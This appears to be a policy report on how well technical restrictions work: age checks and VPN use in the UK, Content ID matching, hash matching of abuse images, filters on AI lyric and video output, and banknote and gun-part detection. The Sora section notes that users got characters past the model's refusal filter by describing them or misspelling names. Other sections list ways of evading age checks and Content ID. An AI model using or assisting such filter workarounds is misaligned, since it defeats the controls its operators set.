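The law covers users in the UK, so a site can limit its age checks to visitors with British IP addresses. However good those checks are, the site won't apply them to a teenager in the UK who uses a VPN to show a foreign address.

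Ofcom counted more than 69 million completed age checks at 32 services between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months (*Report on the use of age assurance*, 2026). By June 2026, 64 of the UK's 100 most popular pornography sites had age checks, including the top ten.

### VPN use after July 2025

Proton, a Swiss company that sells a VPN, announced that hourly sign-ups from the UK had risen by more than 1,400 percent, to over 15 times the usual number, as the new duties took effect. The figure covers a very short period and doesn't show how many people signed up or kept using the service. Proton also had a commercial interest in publicising it.

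The number of people who use a VPN each day is a better measure, but Ofcom has published two different sets of figures for it. The first, which TechRadar's *Ofcom weighs "further action" on VPNs following Online Safety Act* attributed to the data firm Apptopia, showed daily users of VPN apps doubling to about 1.5 million and then falling to 900,000 by November, so the surge looked temporary. In July 2026 Ofcom replaced these figures with estimates from another firm, Similarweb, which put daily users at 2.2 million, up from 1.2 million before 25 July 2025. By the newer estimates, most of the rise has lasted. Neither set includes users' ages or their reasons for using a VPN.

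Surveys of children help answer both questions, but their results differ. The government commissioned one, BMG Research's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026). The VPN Trust Initiative (2026), an industry group, paid the polling company YouGov for another.

| Survey of children aged 11 to 17 | Sample | Had used a VPN | Had used one to get past age limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, March 2026 | 2,167 | 25% in six months | 5% |
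| BMG Research, May 2026 | 2,299 | 22% in three months | 10% at any time, by changing their apparent location |
| VPN Trust Initiative, 2026 | 2,558 | 14% in a year | about 1% |

The three surveys asked different questions, which explains some of the spread in the last column. But those differences don't easily explain why the industry's survey found the fewest VPN users even though it covered the longest period. All three rely on children admitting what they did, and Ofcom warns that its own figure may be too low for that reason.

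Children don't appear to account for most of the rise in VPN use. The charity Childnet found that 23 percent of young people who used VPNs had started in the previous three months, close to the 21 percent who had started a year earlier (Cawthorne, 2025, *New research from Childnet shows that the ‘surge’ in VPN use*). But children in general are a poor guide to the children who look for pornography. In a separate Ofcom survey of people aged 16 and over who had viewed pornography online, 77 percent of the 16- and 17-year-olds had used a VPN at some point.

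### How children get past the checks

BMG Research surveyed 2,299 children between 18 and 29 May 2026. It recruited a nationally representative sample of 2,029, then added 270 recent VPN users and weighted the results so this group didn't distort the totals. Parents usually answered first and then handed over the device, which may have made some children less candid.

Of the children, 39 percent had got round an age check at least once, and another 14 percent had tried and failed. These figures cover every kind of check, including tick boxes and requests for a date of birth, which many services use to enforce a minimum age of 13. Only 45 percent had ever encountered one of the stronger checks that the Online Safety Act calls for, such as a face scan or a request for identity documents.

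The most common method was posing as someone older, which 24 percent of all children had done. Of these, 45 percent gave a false date of birth, 11 percent used a parent's or relative's identification, and 6 percent used altered images or a disguise. The second most common was using location-changing tools, which 10 percent of all children had done. Most of those who got past a check by either method said it was easy.

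More children avoided age checks than got past them. The researchers found that 53 percent had deliberately chosen a website, app or game because it had no check or one they knew was weak. Among those who chose a service without a check, 52 percent wanted games or gaming communities, and only 21 percent wanted adult content, a category that included violence.

The study shows that children often get round age checks, but not how often the stronger checks fail, because its questions didn't cover which check each child had beaten. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report on children’s circumvention behaviours online* reports that Junade Ali, a fellow of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, also identified an apparent statistical error in the study's claim about older teenagers using VPNs without their parents' knowledge. That claim is separate from the figures above.

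### What Ofcom can and cannot measure

In June 2026 someone asked Ofcom, under freedom of information law, for the evidence behind its statements on VPNs, circumvention and movement to other sites. Ofcom refused on 2 July, saying that finding the material would take more than 18 hours (*VPN Usage, Circumvention, Displacement Effects and Age-Assurance Requirements*, 2026). Ofcom answered some of the same questions in its report of 15 July.

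Ofcom knows how many checks its 32 services carried out, which large sites have checks, and roughly how traffic has changed. Daily visits to about 21,000 adult sites fell by around a third after the checks began. The real fall may be smaller, because the traffic data don't include people who switched on a VPN before they began browsing. The data also don't separate children from adults, and in a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child-protection charity, 47 percent of adults said they had cut down on pornography since the checks began.

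Ofcom says it lacks reliable evidence from large enough samples on how many children get past the checks. Results from dating apps are discouraging. In December 2025, 12 percent of internet users aged 15 to 17 visited at least one of the three biggest dating apps, the same share as in May, although the dating services Ofcom examined had introduced checks. Those services have since strengthened them.

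### Moving to sites that ignore the law

American researchers have better data on where users go, because state age-check laws took effect at different times. Louisiana's came first, in January 2023, and 25 states had such laws by January 2026, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking all users, including adults, in nearly all of these states. Its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, kept operating there without checking ages.

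Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, compared Google searches in states that passed an age-verification law with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other states chosen to match their search patterns before the law. Three months after a law passed, searches for the main site that complied were 51 percent lower than in the synthetic control. Searches for the main site that ignored the law were 48.1 percent higher, and searches for VPN services were 23.6 percent higher.

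The percentages don't show that about twice as many people changed sites as turned to a VPN, because each is measured against a different number of searches. People who already have a VPN also don't need to search for one. Once they turn it on, Google may assign their searches to another state, so some of the 51 percent drop may come from people who still visited the site.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided these problems with records from about 550,000 Americans who had agreed to let the measurement company Comscore track their browsing. Comscore knows roughly where each panel member lives, so a VPN doesn't change the location in its records. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the top 25 adult sites before the restrictions:

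- about 50 hours had been on sites that never restricted access, and these continued
- about 30 hours continued on restricted sites, which the economists attribute to VPNs
- about 10 hours moved from restricted sites to sites that ignored the law
- about 10 hours stopped

VPN use accounted for about three times as many hours as changing sites, though the search figures seem to suggest the reverse. But the largest gap was the half of all viewing that the laws never reached, which took no skill to exploit.

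The figure for VPNs is an inference. Brown and colleagues counted all remaining time on restricted sites as circumvention, including any time spent by adults who had proved their age, though they expect this amount to be small because Pornhub had closed entirely. They could not see private browsing, and 87 percent of the devices were desktop computers, whereas most people watch pornography on phones.

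The panel also included only adults. Adults aged 18 to 24 gave up a smaller share of their viewing than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, which suggests that teenagers would also get around the restrictions. But desktop viewing fell more in households with children than in those without, which suggests the opposite. The paper calls this evidence inconclusive.

British users have also moved to sites without age checks, though the largest sites in the UK did comply. Ofcom followed 17 sites that never introduced checks. Ten gained visitors, and one of them grew from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000. Since January 2026 the number of top-100 sites with checks has been falling, because sites without them have climbed into the list. Ofcom has investigated the providers of 88 adult services, and 73 percent of those services then added checks or blocked the UK. It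 has fined seven providers a total of about £4.4 million. Ofcom can keep acting against sites without checks, but only one provider at a time, and users can find another site in a few seconds.

### Lawful users turned away

A site that finds age checks too costly or too unpopular can withdraw from the country that requires them. Ten of the UK's top 100 pornography sites now block British visitors, and Pornhub stopped accepting new UK users in February 2026. This is a clear case of overblocking, because the adults shut out can't get access even by proving their age.

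Brown and colleagues come closest to measuring how much lawful use a location block affects. The laws were aimed at children, but everyone in the panel was an adult entitled to visit these sites, so any browsing time lost in the study was lawful use. About half of the time panel members had spent on the top 25 sites was on ones that later restricted access, and they kept most of that time only by disguising their location.

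Adults can also fail the checks that sites offer. Across the services Ofcom examined, an average of 57.8 percent of users who completed a check were assessed as over 18 or above the challenge age. The others were a mixture of children and adults who looked too young, and Ofcom can't tell how many later passed a second check. Many services have no appeals process, and only six of the 32 services supplied figures on successful appeals, so there isn't enough data to calculate a false positive rate.

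Attempts to stop people from using VPNs to get around these restrictions would turn away still more people. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* warns that age limits create pressure to ban VPNs, block Tor (a network for anonymous browsing), and restrict operating systems that users can modify. All three have many lawful users with no interest in adult sites.

### Identity documents, leaks and small sites

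A strict age check also applies to every adult who wants to enter, as FIPR (2026), a British internet policy think tank, pointed out to the government. Those adults may have to identify themselves to a company that also knows which sexual material they want to see.

Most British users have not so far handed over identity documents. Face scans made up 68 percent of completed checks on the pornography sites Ofcom examined, and checks based on an email address or a phone account made up 12 percent each. When asked how many people had submitted identity documents to adult sites, Ofcom pointed to the pages of its report that contain these percentages (*ID verification statistics*, 2026). Those pages don't give a headcount.

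The best-known leak involved Discord, a chat platform. In October 2025 it disclosed that a breach at a customer-service contractor may have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. The contractor had used the images to review age appeals, which let wrongly blocked adults regain access. In this case, the appeals process created the most sensitive records.

*X-rated Compliance Theater* (Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari, 2026) lists earlier breaches that show what age-check records could reveal. In 2015 attackers exposed about 36 million users of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, including their sexual preferences. Age checks can be designed to store less. One pornography site told Ofcom that its contractor kept faces and documents for up to an hour, and two social media companies said they process such data only on the user's device. France requires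 sites to offer at least one "double anonymity" option, in which no single party can link a person's identity to the site they visit. Users have to trust that the companies work this way, because outsiders can't easily check.

Each check is cheap, at a median price of about £0.06. Most services that reported their set-up costs put them in the tens of thousands of pounds. At the median price, a free site with 100,000 visitors a month would pay £6,000 to check each of them once. It would pay again whenever it failed to recognise a returning visitor, which happens often on sites without accounts. A subscription site can absorb this more easily than one funded by advertising. Losing visitors may cost a site more than the checks do. Of the roughly 200 pornography sites that Ofcom compared, about 90 percent of the most visited have checks, but 25 percent or fewer of the least visited do. Several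 organisations told Ofcom that costs had contributed to decisions to leave the UK or block users there.

### Casual and accidental access

Supporters of age checks can answer much of this criticism by arguing that a check succeeds if it keeps out children who are curious or who arrive by mistake. Few people think shops should stop asking for proof of age just because a teenager can get an older brother to buy the beer.

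Ofcom has some evidence for this. It tracked the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14 for four weeks each, between October 2025 and March 2026. Eight percent visited a pornography site, and half of those went only to sites with checks. Eighty-seven percent of all visits lasted less than 30 seconds, in many cases too short for the child to have got past a check. Five of the children had also visited such sites during an earlier round of tracking, before the checks began. Their combined visits to Pornhub fell from 122 in that round to eight in the later one, a large drop, though five children are far too few to prove anything.

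The same study shows that finding another site takes little effort. One 14-year-old boy visited only Pornhub in the first round and 25 sites in the second. Almost half of the sites the children visited had no age check. When Ofcom tried general searches for pornography on Google in May 2026, a third of the first-page results led to sites with neither an age check nor a block on UK visitors. Age checks protect curious children well if they give up at the first one, but may not if they click on the next result.

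Age checks on pornography sites can't protect children who happen to see explicit material in a social media feed. Among children who had recently seen explicit sexual content, 40 percent told BMG Research that they had last come across it while scrolling, and 25 percent that they had searched for it. Social media companies also have duties under the Act, but the share of 11- to 17-year-olds who reported seeing some kind of harmful content online was 70 percent before July 2025 and 73 percent a few months after.

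Lavermicocca and colleagues surveyed 154 adult sites in four European countries and concluded that many of their age checks do more to satisfy regulators than to keep children out. They accept that regulators may only want to reduce low-effort access, but argue that even a weak check exposes adults to real privacy risks, which its benefits may not justify. Whether a check is justified therefore depends largely on its design. If a phone estimates the user's age from a selfie and deletes the picture, keeping out some curious 12-year-olds is probably worth the trouble to adults. A company that stores copies of passports needs much better evidence that its check works, and neither Ofcom nor the American researchers can yet provide that evidence for children.

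## Matching uploads against lists of known material

Age checks and location blocks depend on facts about a person that a website can only estimate. A video platform looking for pirated songs has better evidence because it can compare the uploaded file with the original. Hash matching, often called fingerprinting for music or video, automates that comparison. YouTube uses it to enforce copyright, and many online services use it to find images of child sexual abuse. It is very good at recognising known material, but a match doesn't always show that the upload is forbidden.

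### How Content ID works

YouTube launched its matching system, Content ID, in 2007, the year the media company Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion over its users' uploads. Participating studios and record labels send YouTube copies of works they own, along with the titles and the countries where they hold the rights. YouTube computes a fingerprint from each copy and scans every upload for a match.

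*Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026) uses a patent by Google employees to explain how Content ID matches music. The system first looks for the same recording. If it finds none, it compares the melody, so it can also recognise cover versions. One upload can match several references, and a label may claim the recording while a publisher claims the composition.

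More than 99 percent of claims arise automatically, and YouTube handles each match as the rightsholder has instructed in advance. It can block the video, leave it up and track its audience, or leave it up and pay the rightsholder from the advertising. The instruction may differ by country. In 2025 rightsholders chose to take the money in more than 90 percent of claims, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, and by the end of 2024 the system had paid them over $12 billion. Most claims therefore work like an automatic licence. However, YouTube blocks vertical videos of one to three minutes while any claim on them is active, even if the rightsholder only wanted the revenue, according to its *Learn about Content ID claims*.

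An uploader who accepts a claim can leave it in place, or mute or cut the claimed part. An uploader who disputes it has to persuade the claimant, because YouTube doesn't judge copyright disputes. The claimant has 30 days to release or reinstate the claim, which lapses if the claimant doesn't answer. If the claimant reinstates it, the uploader can appeal, and the claimant then has seven days to drop the claim or file a formal request to remove the video. If the request is valid, YouTube removes the video and puts a copyright strike on the uploader's account. The uploader can then send a counter-notice, and YouTube restores the video unless the claimant shows within ten business days that it has filed a lawsuit. Only 10,698 claims reached this last stage in 2025, and fewer than 1 percent of them led to a lawsuit.

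### Why few disputes do not mean few errors

Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, 14 percent more than the year before. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51 percent, and won 67.42 percent of those disputes. That makes about 8.66 million successful disputes, or one for every 290 claims. Uploaders who lost and appealed won 75 percent of the time.

These figures would show a low error rate only if nearly everyone who received a wrong claim disputed it. Many people have little reason to. If a holiday video earned no money, for example, a claim on it costs the uploader nothing. Disputing also carries some risk. YouTube warns that a dispute without a valid reason can end in a removal request and a strike, and few uploaders can be sure what counts as a valid reason.

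The 8.66 million successful disputes are therefore consistent with very different error rates, and YouTube's statistics can't show which is closest to the truth. If every wrongly claimed uploader disputed and won, about 0.35 percent of claims were wrong. If only one in ten did, 3.5 percent were wrong, or roughly 87 million claims a year. If one in fifty did, 17 percent were wrong.

The uploaders' success rate is also hard to interpret, because they win whenever the claimant fails to answer. A label may let a valid claim lapse if the revenue isn't worth an employee's time. Arnórsson and colleagues cite a study of 29 disputes (Berkowitz, 2023) in which rightsholders expressly accepted eight and let the other 21 expire. Some uploaders also lose because a claimant insists on a claim it has no right to make.

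Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Article 17* argued in June 2024 that wrongful blocking is real but marginal. In the second half of 2023, uploaders filed 94,343 appeals through a fast route open only for blocked videos, and about 55 percent succeeded. The post estimated that around 50,000 blocks were unjustified, or 0.005 percent of the 1.02 billion claims in that period. But more than 90 percent of those claims only redirected money and could not have led to this kind of appeal. Excluding those claims raises the rate at least tenfold, to about 0.05 percent, which still omits wrongful blocks that were not appealed by this route. The post is more persuasive in arguing that disputes over revenue affect far more people than blocking does.

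### What an outside test found

To avoid the problem of silent uploaders, Arnórsson and colleagues uploaded videos themselves. They paired a blank screen with music whose legal status they knew, and kept the videos private. One group contained 30-second snippets of copyrighted commercial recordings. The other contained classical pieces whose copyright had expired, in recordings released under free licences. YouTube's rules exclude such recordings from Content ID, so none of these videos should have drawn a claim.

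| Music in the video | Videos | Claimed | Not claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected commercial recordings | 4,000 | 54.6% | 45.4% |
| Free recordings of old classical pieces | 790 | 45.4% | 54.6% |

The matching identified the right work in 97.9 percent of claims on commercial recordings. For classical music, it identified the right composition in 92.6 percent of claims, but always attached it to the wrong recording. For example, it might match a 1960s performance of a Bach suite to a 2010 recording by someone else.

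Most of the problems came from the entries rightsholders had put on the list. YouTube doesn't ask them when a copyright expires, so an old claim stays in force until somebody disputes it. One claimant appeared in 19 percent of the claims on the free recordings, and some claims rested on false information about the composer. A piece by Joseph Haydn, who lived in the eighteenth century, was listed as a work by Béla Bartók, who died in 1945.

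Differences in copyright terms between countries caused further errors. Shostakovich's First Symphony is out of copyright in the United States but protected in the EU until 2045, so Content ID should claim it only in the EU. The researchers tested 630 compositions, all still protected in the EU. Of the claims on compositions whose American copyright had expired, 49 percent still applied in the United States. Rightsholders seem to set the territory for a composer's whole catalogue rather than for each piece.

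Classical music is an unusually hard case for Content ID because different orchestras playing the same notes sound much alike. Most uploads contain something else, so the 45 percent rate for free recordings doesn't mean that nearly half of all claims are wrong. Not all of the missed 45 percent of commercial recordings were matching errors either, because many belonged to owners who had never supplied a reference file or had chosen not to claim. The paper is a preliminary draft, though *Out of Tune?*, an earlier conference abstract by Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert on the same work, reported the same two rates.

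### Access, evasion and cost

Only 7,626 rightsholders had access to Content ID in 2025, and the 4,454 who used it accounted for 99.48 percent of all copyright actions on YouTube. Other rightsholders can use a web form or a narrower matching tool, or pay an intermediary that has access. In the test, recordings from the three major labels drew a claim about 94 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for independent labels. The gap was largest for obscure songs. Some small labels may have decided that the revenue wouldn't cover an intermediary's fee.

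YouTube restricts access to Content ID because it fears abuse. Its reviewers judged that more than 6 percent of removal requests sent through the open web form in 2025 were probably false claims of ownership, over ten times the rate for its other removal tools. A false entry in Content ID does more damage than a false request because the entry applies to every matching upload. In its transparency report for the second half of 2022, YouTube described a news channel that had submitted NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover as its own. Content ID then made claims against other channels that used the footage, including NASA's. Opening the system to more musicians would protect more of their work, but YouTube would have to check many more entries.

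People try to get past Content ID by mirroring the picture, putting a frame around it or changing the pitch of the sound. YouTube can respond by accepting looser matches, but if they are too loose, Content ID will also flag works that merely resemble the original. A provider faces the same trade-off when it sets the threshold for a classifier.

Pirated films do get past Content ID, YouTube's matching system. TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* describes unauthorised copies, many uploaded between July 2024 and May 2025, that together drew more than 250 million views. More than 200,000 people watched Disney's new *Lilo & Stitch* on YouTube around the time it reached cinemas. YouTube replied that Content ID had flagged 2.2 billion videos in the past year, but that number doesn't show how many it missed.

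YouTube has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its copyright tools, and Meta and TikTok have built similar systems. A small platform can't spend that much, but it can license matching technology from a specialist company such as Audible Magic, or wait for complaints and remove what rightsholders report. EU law doesn't require a service to screen uploads in advance if it has operated in the EU for less than three years and has an annual turnover below €10 million. The service must still seek licences and act on complaints. Once it averages more than 5 million visitors a month, it must also try to keep reported works from being uploaded again.

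### Quotation, parody and Article 17

A film critic and a pirate may upload the same 20 seconds of a film. Content ID can identify the clip in both videos, but the critic's use may be lawful because of the critic's commentary, which is not part of the clip's fingerprint.

EU lawmakers ran into this problem when they wrote Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive, which makes large platforms liable for works their users upload without permission. A platform without a licence escapes liability if it tried to get one, made "best efforts" to keep out the works that rightsholders had identified, and acted quickly on complaints. The same article forbids platforms and rightsholders to cooperate in a way that blocks lawful uploads. It requires that users throughout the EU be able to rely on exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche.

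Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to strike down the filtering duty, arguing that it threatened freedom of expression. In April 2022 the court refused but interpreted the duty narrowly, according to its press release, *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022). It accepted that large platforms have to use automatic filters in practice, but held that a filter would violate freedom of expression if it might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content. Platforms also can't be required to block material if they would need to make an independent legal assessment to know that it was unlawful. The court added, in a passage quoted in IPPT's *CJEU* (2022), that copyright exceptions vary between member states, so an upload that is lawful in one country may be unlawful in another.

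After the ruling, the ban on blocking lawful uploads takes priority. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog, platforms must ensure that lawful content stays available, but they owe rightsholders only their best efforts. Under this reading, a platform can block a full copy of a new film on a match alone, but a match on a clip inside a longer video is at most a reason to investigate further.

Most governments left it to platforms and courts to work out how. COMMUNIA's *The Post-DSM Copyright Report* (2026), by a group that campaigns for users' rights, found that most member states merely repeated the directive's ban on blocking lawful uploads. A few went further, including Germany, whose 2021 law presumes that certain uploads are lawful and keeps them online while a complaint is pending. To qualify, a video must generally use less than half of someone else's work and combine it with other material.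 It must also either take no more than 15 seconds of film or sound, without earning significant money, or carry the uploader's statement that the use is permitted. Software can check the 15-second limit, but a filter that relies on it will be wrong about some short copies that infringe and some long quotations that don't.

The legal test is much less mechanical. In April 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a two-second drum sequence that the producers of a German song had taken from the band Kraftwerk and looped. Its press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (2026), defines pastiche as a work that evokes an earlier one, differs noticeably from it, and uses parts of it in a recognisable "artistic or creative dialogue". A fingerprint can match the two seconds, but it can't determine whether the song uses them in such a dialogue.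 The court made the test easier for software in one respect, because a pastiche need only be recognisable to someone who knows the original, and nobody has to prove what the artist intended. A program that examined the whole song could at least attempt that judgment, although its answer would often be uncertain.

Article 17 also gives users a complaints procedure with human review. This helps after a wrongful block, but a joke about this week's news may be worthless by the time it is restored. Many creators avoid the risk by changing their work. The digital-rights group EFF reports that video reviewers choose the shortest excerpt rather than the one that best makes their point, and that music critics rarely include the songs they discuss. YouTube's dispute figures don't include these changes, because a video cut down before upload never draws a claim.

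### Known images of child abuse

Child abuse images raise almost none of these difficulties about context. No one has a right to quote or parody them, and sharing one is a crime in nearly every circumstance. If the list is right, a match comes close to proving that the file is illegal.

The simplest kind of hash changes completely if a single pixel in the picture changes, so it finds only exact copies. Services therefore also use hashes that reflect what the picture looks like. The best known is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed. It reduces a picture to a standard small version and records how brightness varies across it, so a resized copy produces nearly the same hash. A service reports a match when two hashes are close enough. Microsoft provides PhotoDNA free to online services, according to a glossary by MCDAA, so cost is less of an obstacle here than it is for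 copyright.

The US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit described Google's procedure in *United States v. Brillhart* (July 2026). Google stores hashes of images that people have already examined and classified. If a suspect file matches a stored hash, Google sends the file to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house that passes such reports to the police. If it doesn't match, a Google employee looks at the file and may add its hash to the store.

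### What the German police figures show

Germany publishes unusually clear figures on what happens to these reports. Its interior ministry, federal police (BKA) and commissioner for child abuse counted 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, of which 106,353, or 51.7 percent, were relevant under German criminal law (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). The share for 2023 was 49.6 percent, based on 89,336 relevant reports in a government reply published by the Bundestag (2025) and a total of 180,287 in a BKA chart.

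The German totals combine every kind of report that American companies send, so they don't show that hash matching is wrong half the time. They include images found by matching, new images picked out by classifiers or reported by users, and suspected abuse of children in online conversations. The police don't publish the share of relevant reports for each kind. Companies also report under American rules, so a report can describe an image correctly even if nothing in it is punishable under German law. To find the useful reports in 2024, the police had to sort through more than 99,000 that were not relevant under criminal law.

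Even fewer cases go further. According to heise online's *Sexual abuse*, the head of the federal police said that his office had forwarded cases from the 2024 reports to the state authorities about 16,000 times, and that its staff were already overwhelmed. Several reports may concern the same suspect, which would explain part of the drop. Sending a report takes an online service very little effort, while the police have to assign a person to read it.

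### A wrong entry on the list

A man named Lawshe kept legal adult pornography in his Verizon cloud storage. Two of his pictures matched hashes on a list from NCMEC, which had tagged one as "apparent" child abuse material and the other as "unconfirmed". Verizon's contractor Synchronoss reported both, and police investigated and arrested him. Lawshe says that anyone who had looked at the pictures would have seen adults. In one report, Synchronoss stated that it had viewed the whole image and that it showed a prepubescent child. Lawshe says this was false. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Verizon and Its Cloud Vendor Must Face Lawsuit for Reporting “CSAM” That Wasn’t* (2025) reports that a court allowed his suit to go ahead.

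Verizon disputes part of this account. It told the court that NCMEC doesn't inform it when an image is unconfirmed, according to the law firm Perkins Coie, and warned that the ruling could discourage companies from looking for abuse material at all. But if Lawshe's description is accurate, the matching program correctly identified pictures that were on the list, but the list was wrong. The same mistake would have affected any other customer who had stored those pictures.

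A person who opened the files before reporting them could have caught the error. American judges disagree about how much that step matters. The police normally need a warrant to open someone's private files, but not to repeat a search that a private party has already made. In *Brillhart*, the Eleventh Circuit held that Google's hash match counted as such a search. According to the case note *CA11*, two other appeals courts agree and three disagree. Those three courts' rulings give companies a practical reason to have an employee look at the files first, which costs money and exposes the employee to the images.

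### When a model makes something new

Matching can only find copies of material that somebody has already identified. An AI model sometimes reproduces text or pictures from its training data, but most of its output is new and so is on no list. Anthropic, for example, uses hash matching to find most of the child abuse material it reports, but needs a classifier to find the rest. Once someone has identified a generated image, its hash can be added to the list to block further copies.

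Song lyrics are the AI case closest to Content ID. Models can memorise a popular song and write it out word for word, and a provider can compare an answer with a collection of lyrics before the user sees it. In October 2023 Universal Music, Concord and other publishers sued Anthropic over lyrics that its model Claude had learned and reproduced. They settled part of the dispute in an agreement that a federal judge in California approved in January 2025. Anthropic promised to keep its existing safeguards against reproducing lyrics and to apply them to new models. It may change the safeguards as long as they don't become less effective. If the publishers find that Claude still gives out their lyrics, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate and say in writing either how and when it will fix the problem or that it won't.

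The agreement prescribes no technique or maximum error rate. It relies on publishers to test the model and report failures, much as rightsholders have to search YouTube for copies that Content ID missed. It also covers new works derived from the publishers' songs, which are much harder to detect than copied verses. A translation shares almost no words with the original, and a parody may closely follow a song's rhythm and rhymes and still be lawful. A filter that matches only the original words will miss both, and it may block a student who wants two lines for an essay.

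The safeguards also left open the larger dispute over whether Anthropic was allowed to copy the lyrics, because a filter on answers can only keep them from users. In March 2025 the judge refused to stop Anthropic from training on the publishers' lyrics while the case continued. The publishers filed a second suit in January 2026 over more than 20,000 songs.

Cartoon characters are harder to filter than lyrics because copyright in a character covers more than any particular drawing of it. A model can show Mickey Mouse in a pose and setting that no artist ever drew, so the filter has no original image to match and must recognise the character itself.

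OpenAI met this problem as soon as it launched its video app Sora on 30 September 2025. Users filled the app with famous characters from cartoons and games, since OpenAI had at first left it to rightsholders to request exclusions. Within days its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rightsholders more detailed control, closer to an opt-in system. He also proposed sharing revenue with those who allowed their characters to appear, similar to the choice Content ID offers. Sora then began to refuse many requests because the result might be too similar to someone else's content. Users could sometimes still get a character by describing it or misspelling its name. Checking the finished video avoids that trick, but it requires a judgment about how closely a cartoon mouse may resemble Mickey, which can be the subject of long legal disputes.

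In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Under such a licence, a filter must allow the characters a rightsholder has approved and block the rest, so it needs a current list of permissions as well as a way to recognise characters. The arrangement was never tested for long, because OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora, and the Disney deal ended too.

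Such a video can also be lawful without the owner's permission if it is pastiche. The Court of Justice's definition of pastiche includes open imitation of a style, tribute and humorous criticism, as long as the new work differs noticeably from the old one. Migliore, in the 2026 comment *From Sampling to Generative AI*, thinks the ruling may have far-reaching consequences for AI-generated material. If some of that material qualifies as pastiche, a filter that refuses every recognisable character will also block videos that Europeans are entitled to make.

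## Printers and editing software that refuse banknotes and gun parts

A colour photocopier can refuse to copy banknotes without the huge collection of reference files that Content ID compares each upload with, because central banks print a mark on the notes that machines can detect. Copiers, scanners and image editors can reproduce almost any picture, so their refusal to reproduce banknotes is probably the closest older precedent for an AI model that refuses one illegal use. New York and California now want 3D printers to refuse to print gun parts, which carry no such mark.

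### How machines recognise a banknote

Since about 1996, many banknotes have carried a pattern of small rings hidden in the decoration. On the American $20 note, the rings are the zeros in a scatter of tiny yellow 20s. Five rings form a group, and the distances between them are always the same, so a copier can detect the group whichever way the note lies on the glass. Central banks have never officially described the pattern. The computer scientist Markus Kuhn noticed it on the 10-euro note in early 2002, while experimenting with a Xerox copier that would not copy banknotes. He called it the EURion constellation because it reminded him of Orion.

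Image-editing software relies on a different mark. In May 2000 the central bank governors of the G10, a group of rich countries, approved work on a system to deter counterfeiting with home computers, according to the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which developed it. The system is based on a digital watermark from the American company Digimarc that the banks embed in a note's artwork, Currency News reports. A program with the detection software can find the watermark in a scan and refuse to process the picture.

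Adobe added the software to its image editor Photoshop in October 2003, and users found that the new version wouldn't open pictures of money. A spokesman said Adobe wasn't the first company to do this, according to Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004).

### Who paid, and what the system achieves

Companies adopted the banknote-detection code voluntarily. The US Federal Reserve asked the industry for help, and the central banks gave companies the code free of charge. The central banks also pay Digimarc under a contract that runs to the end of 2029. Software companies therefore bore little of the cost, and they lost few legitimate customers, which may explain why the banks didn't need a law.

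The group says that its technology deters digital counterfeiting, but there seems to be no public estimate of how many forgeries it has prevented. Such an estimate would be hard to produce because central banks keep adding other security features to their notes and people in many countries use less cash than they used to. The Federal Reserve also refused to say how many companies had adopted the software, citing confidentiality agreements, so outsiders can't compare products that have it with products that don't.

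Someone who knows about the check can get around it without much difficulty by using an older program or one whose makers never adopted the software. Professional forgers with printing presses may not need an office copier at all. The system mainly obstructs amateurs with home scanners, who also have to imitate the paper and the hologram.

The check also blocks some lawful copies. American law allows colour pictures of banknotes if they are one-sided and either less than three quarters or more than one and a half times the real size, and if the maker destroys the files afterwards. Photoshop can't determine how large a picture will be printed, so it may block a designer from making a poster of a giant dollar bill. Some cheques and property deeds also carry the rings, so a copier may block their owners from copying them. Nobody has published a count of these refusals. They are probably few,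 because most people never need a good picture of a banknote. Unrelated pictures should be blocked even less often, since hardly anyone has a reason to print the same pattern on anything else.

### Laws on 3D printers

A 3D printer builds an object by laying down thin layers of plastic or another material. People have printed guns from downloadable designs since 2013. Printed guns have no serial numbers, and people who couldn't pass a background check can make them at home.

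It is uncertain how often printed guns are used in crimes. Police reported recovering roughly 1,600 privately made guns in crimes to federal authorities in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to Lieb's *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026), but those counts don't separate printed guns from guns assembled from kits. The advocacy group Everytown for Gun Safety found that recoveries of printed guns rose by 1,000 percent between 2020 and 2024. In California, however, recoveries of homemade guns of all kinds fell by 23 percent between 2021 and 2023, according to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026).

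Three states considered bills this year to make printers block such parts:

| | New York | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law since May 2026 | Law since September 2026 | Died in committee, March 2026 |
| Who sets the standard | An expert working group, then a state agency | ASTM International, then the state's Department of Justice | The attorney general |
| Start of the sales ban | One year after the state issues rules | One year after the state issues rules | July 2027 |
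| If the technology isn't ready | The ban waits | The ban may never start | No exception |

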